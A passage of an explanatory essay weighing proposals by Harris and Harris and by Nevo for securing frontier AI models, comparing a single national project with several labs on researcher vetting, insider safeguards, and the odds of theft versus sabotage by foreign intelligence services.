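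Government security could slow the research. Several officials told the brothers that the ordinary process for top secret clearances takes too long and still misses useful information. The brothers argue that losing to China through excessive caution would be as bad as losing through theft, so they want faster vetting and better tools for working under tight security.

Vetting would be especially difficult because many researchers come from abroad. A senior researcher at one leading lab estimated that well over half of researchers were foreign-born. National laboratories can already hire some foreigners under a special authorisation, which Harris and Harris would expand. Excluding people by nationality would be a mistake because some would take what they know to a competitor in another country. It would also miss American citizens with relatives in China, whom Harris and Harris say China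 also pressures.

A national project would also give one government control of the most powerful AI, and secrecy would leave few outsiders able to object to how that AI was used. The brothers take this risk seriously and want safeguards like those for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or small group could take control. These safeguards have to work against the people in charge of the project, whom better locks and shielding wouldn't stop.

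Whether a single national project would be safer from attack than several labs depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose five labs each have a 40 per cent chance of losing their best model to a foreign intelligence service, while a well-protected national project has a 20 per cent chance. If the labs' models are about equally good, the service needs only one, and it has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one. Merging the labs into the national project would make theft much less likely. But if the same figures applied to sabotage, the service would have only a 1 per cent chance of stopping all five labs, compared with a 20 per cent chance of stopping the single project.

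Harris and Harris expect such a site to attract sabotage and even military attack. They add that sabotage can lead to theft, because a project that loses its secure building may have to continue in a less secure one. More officials and contractors would also have access to the work, and American agencies have had many breaches.

The small sites that Nevo proposes would avoid many of these problems. Labs could keep their researchers and most of their work where they are, and move only the models that would do the most harm if stolen. The labs' ideas would remain exposed. But government testers could attack a small site using everything they know, and find out whether secret knowledge makes a site much harder to steal from before anyone spends tens of billions of dollars on a large one.
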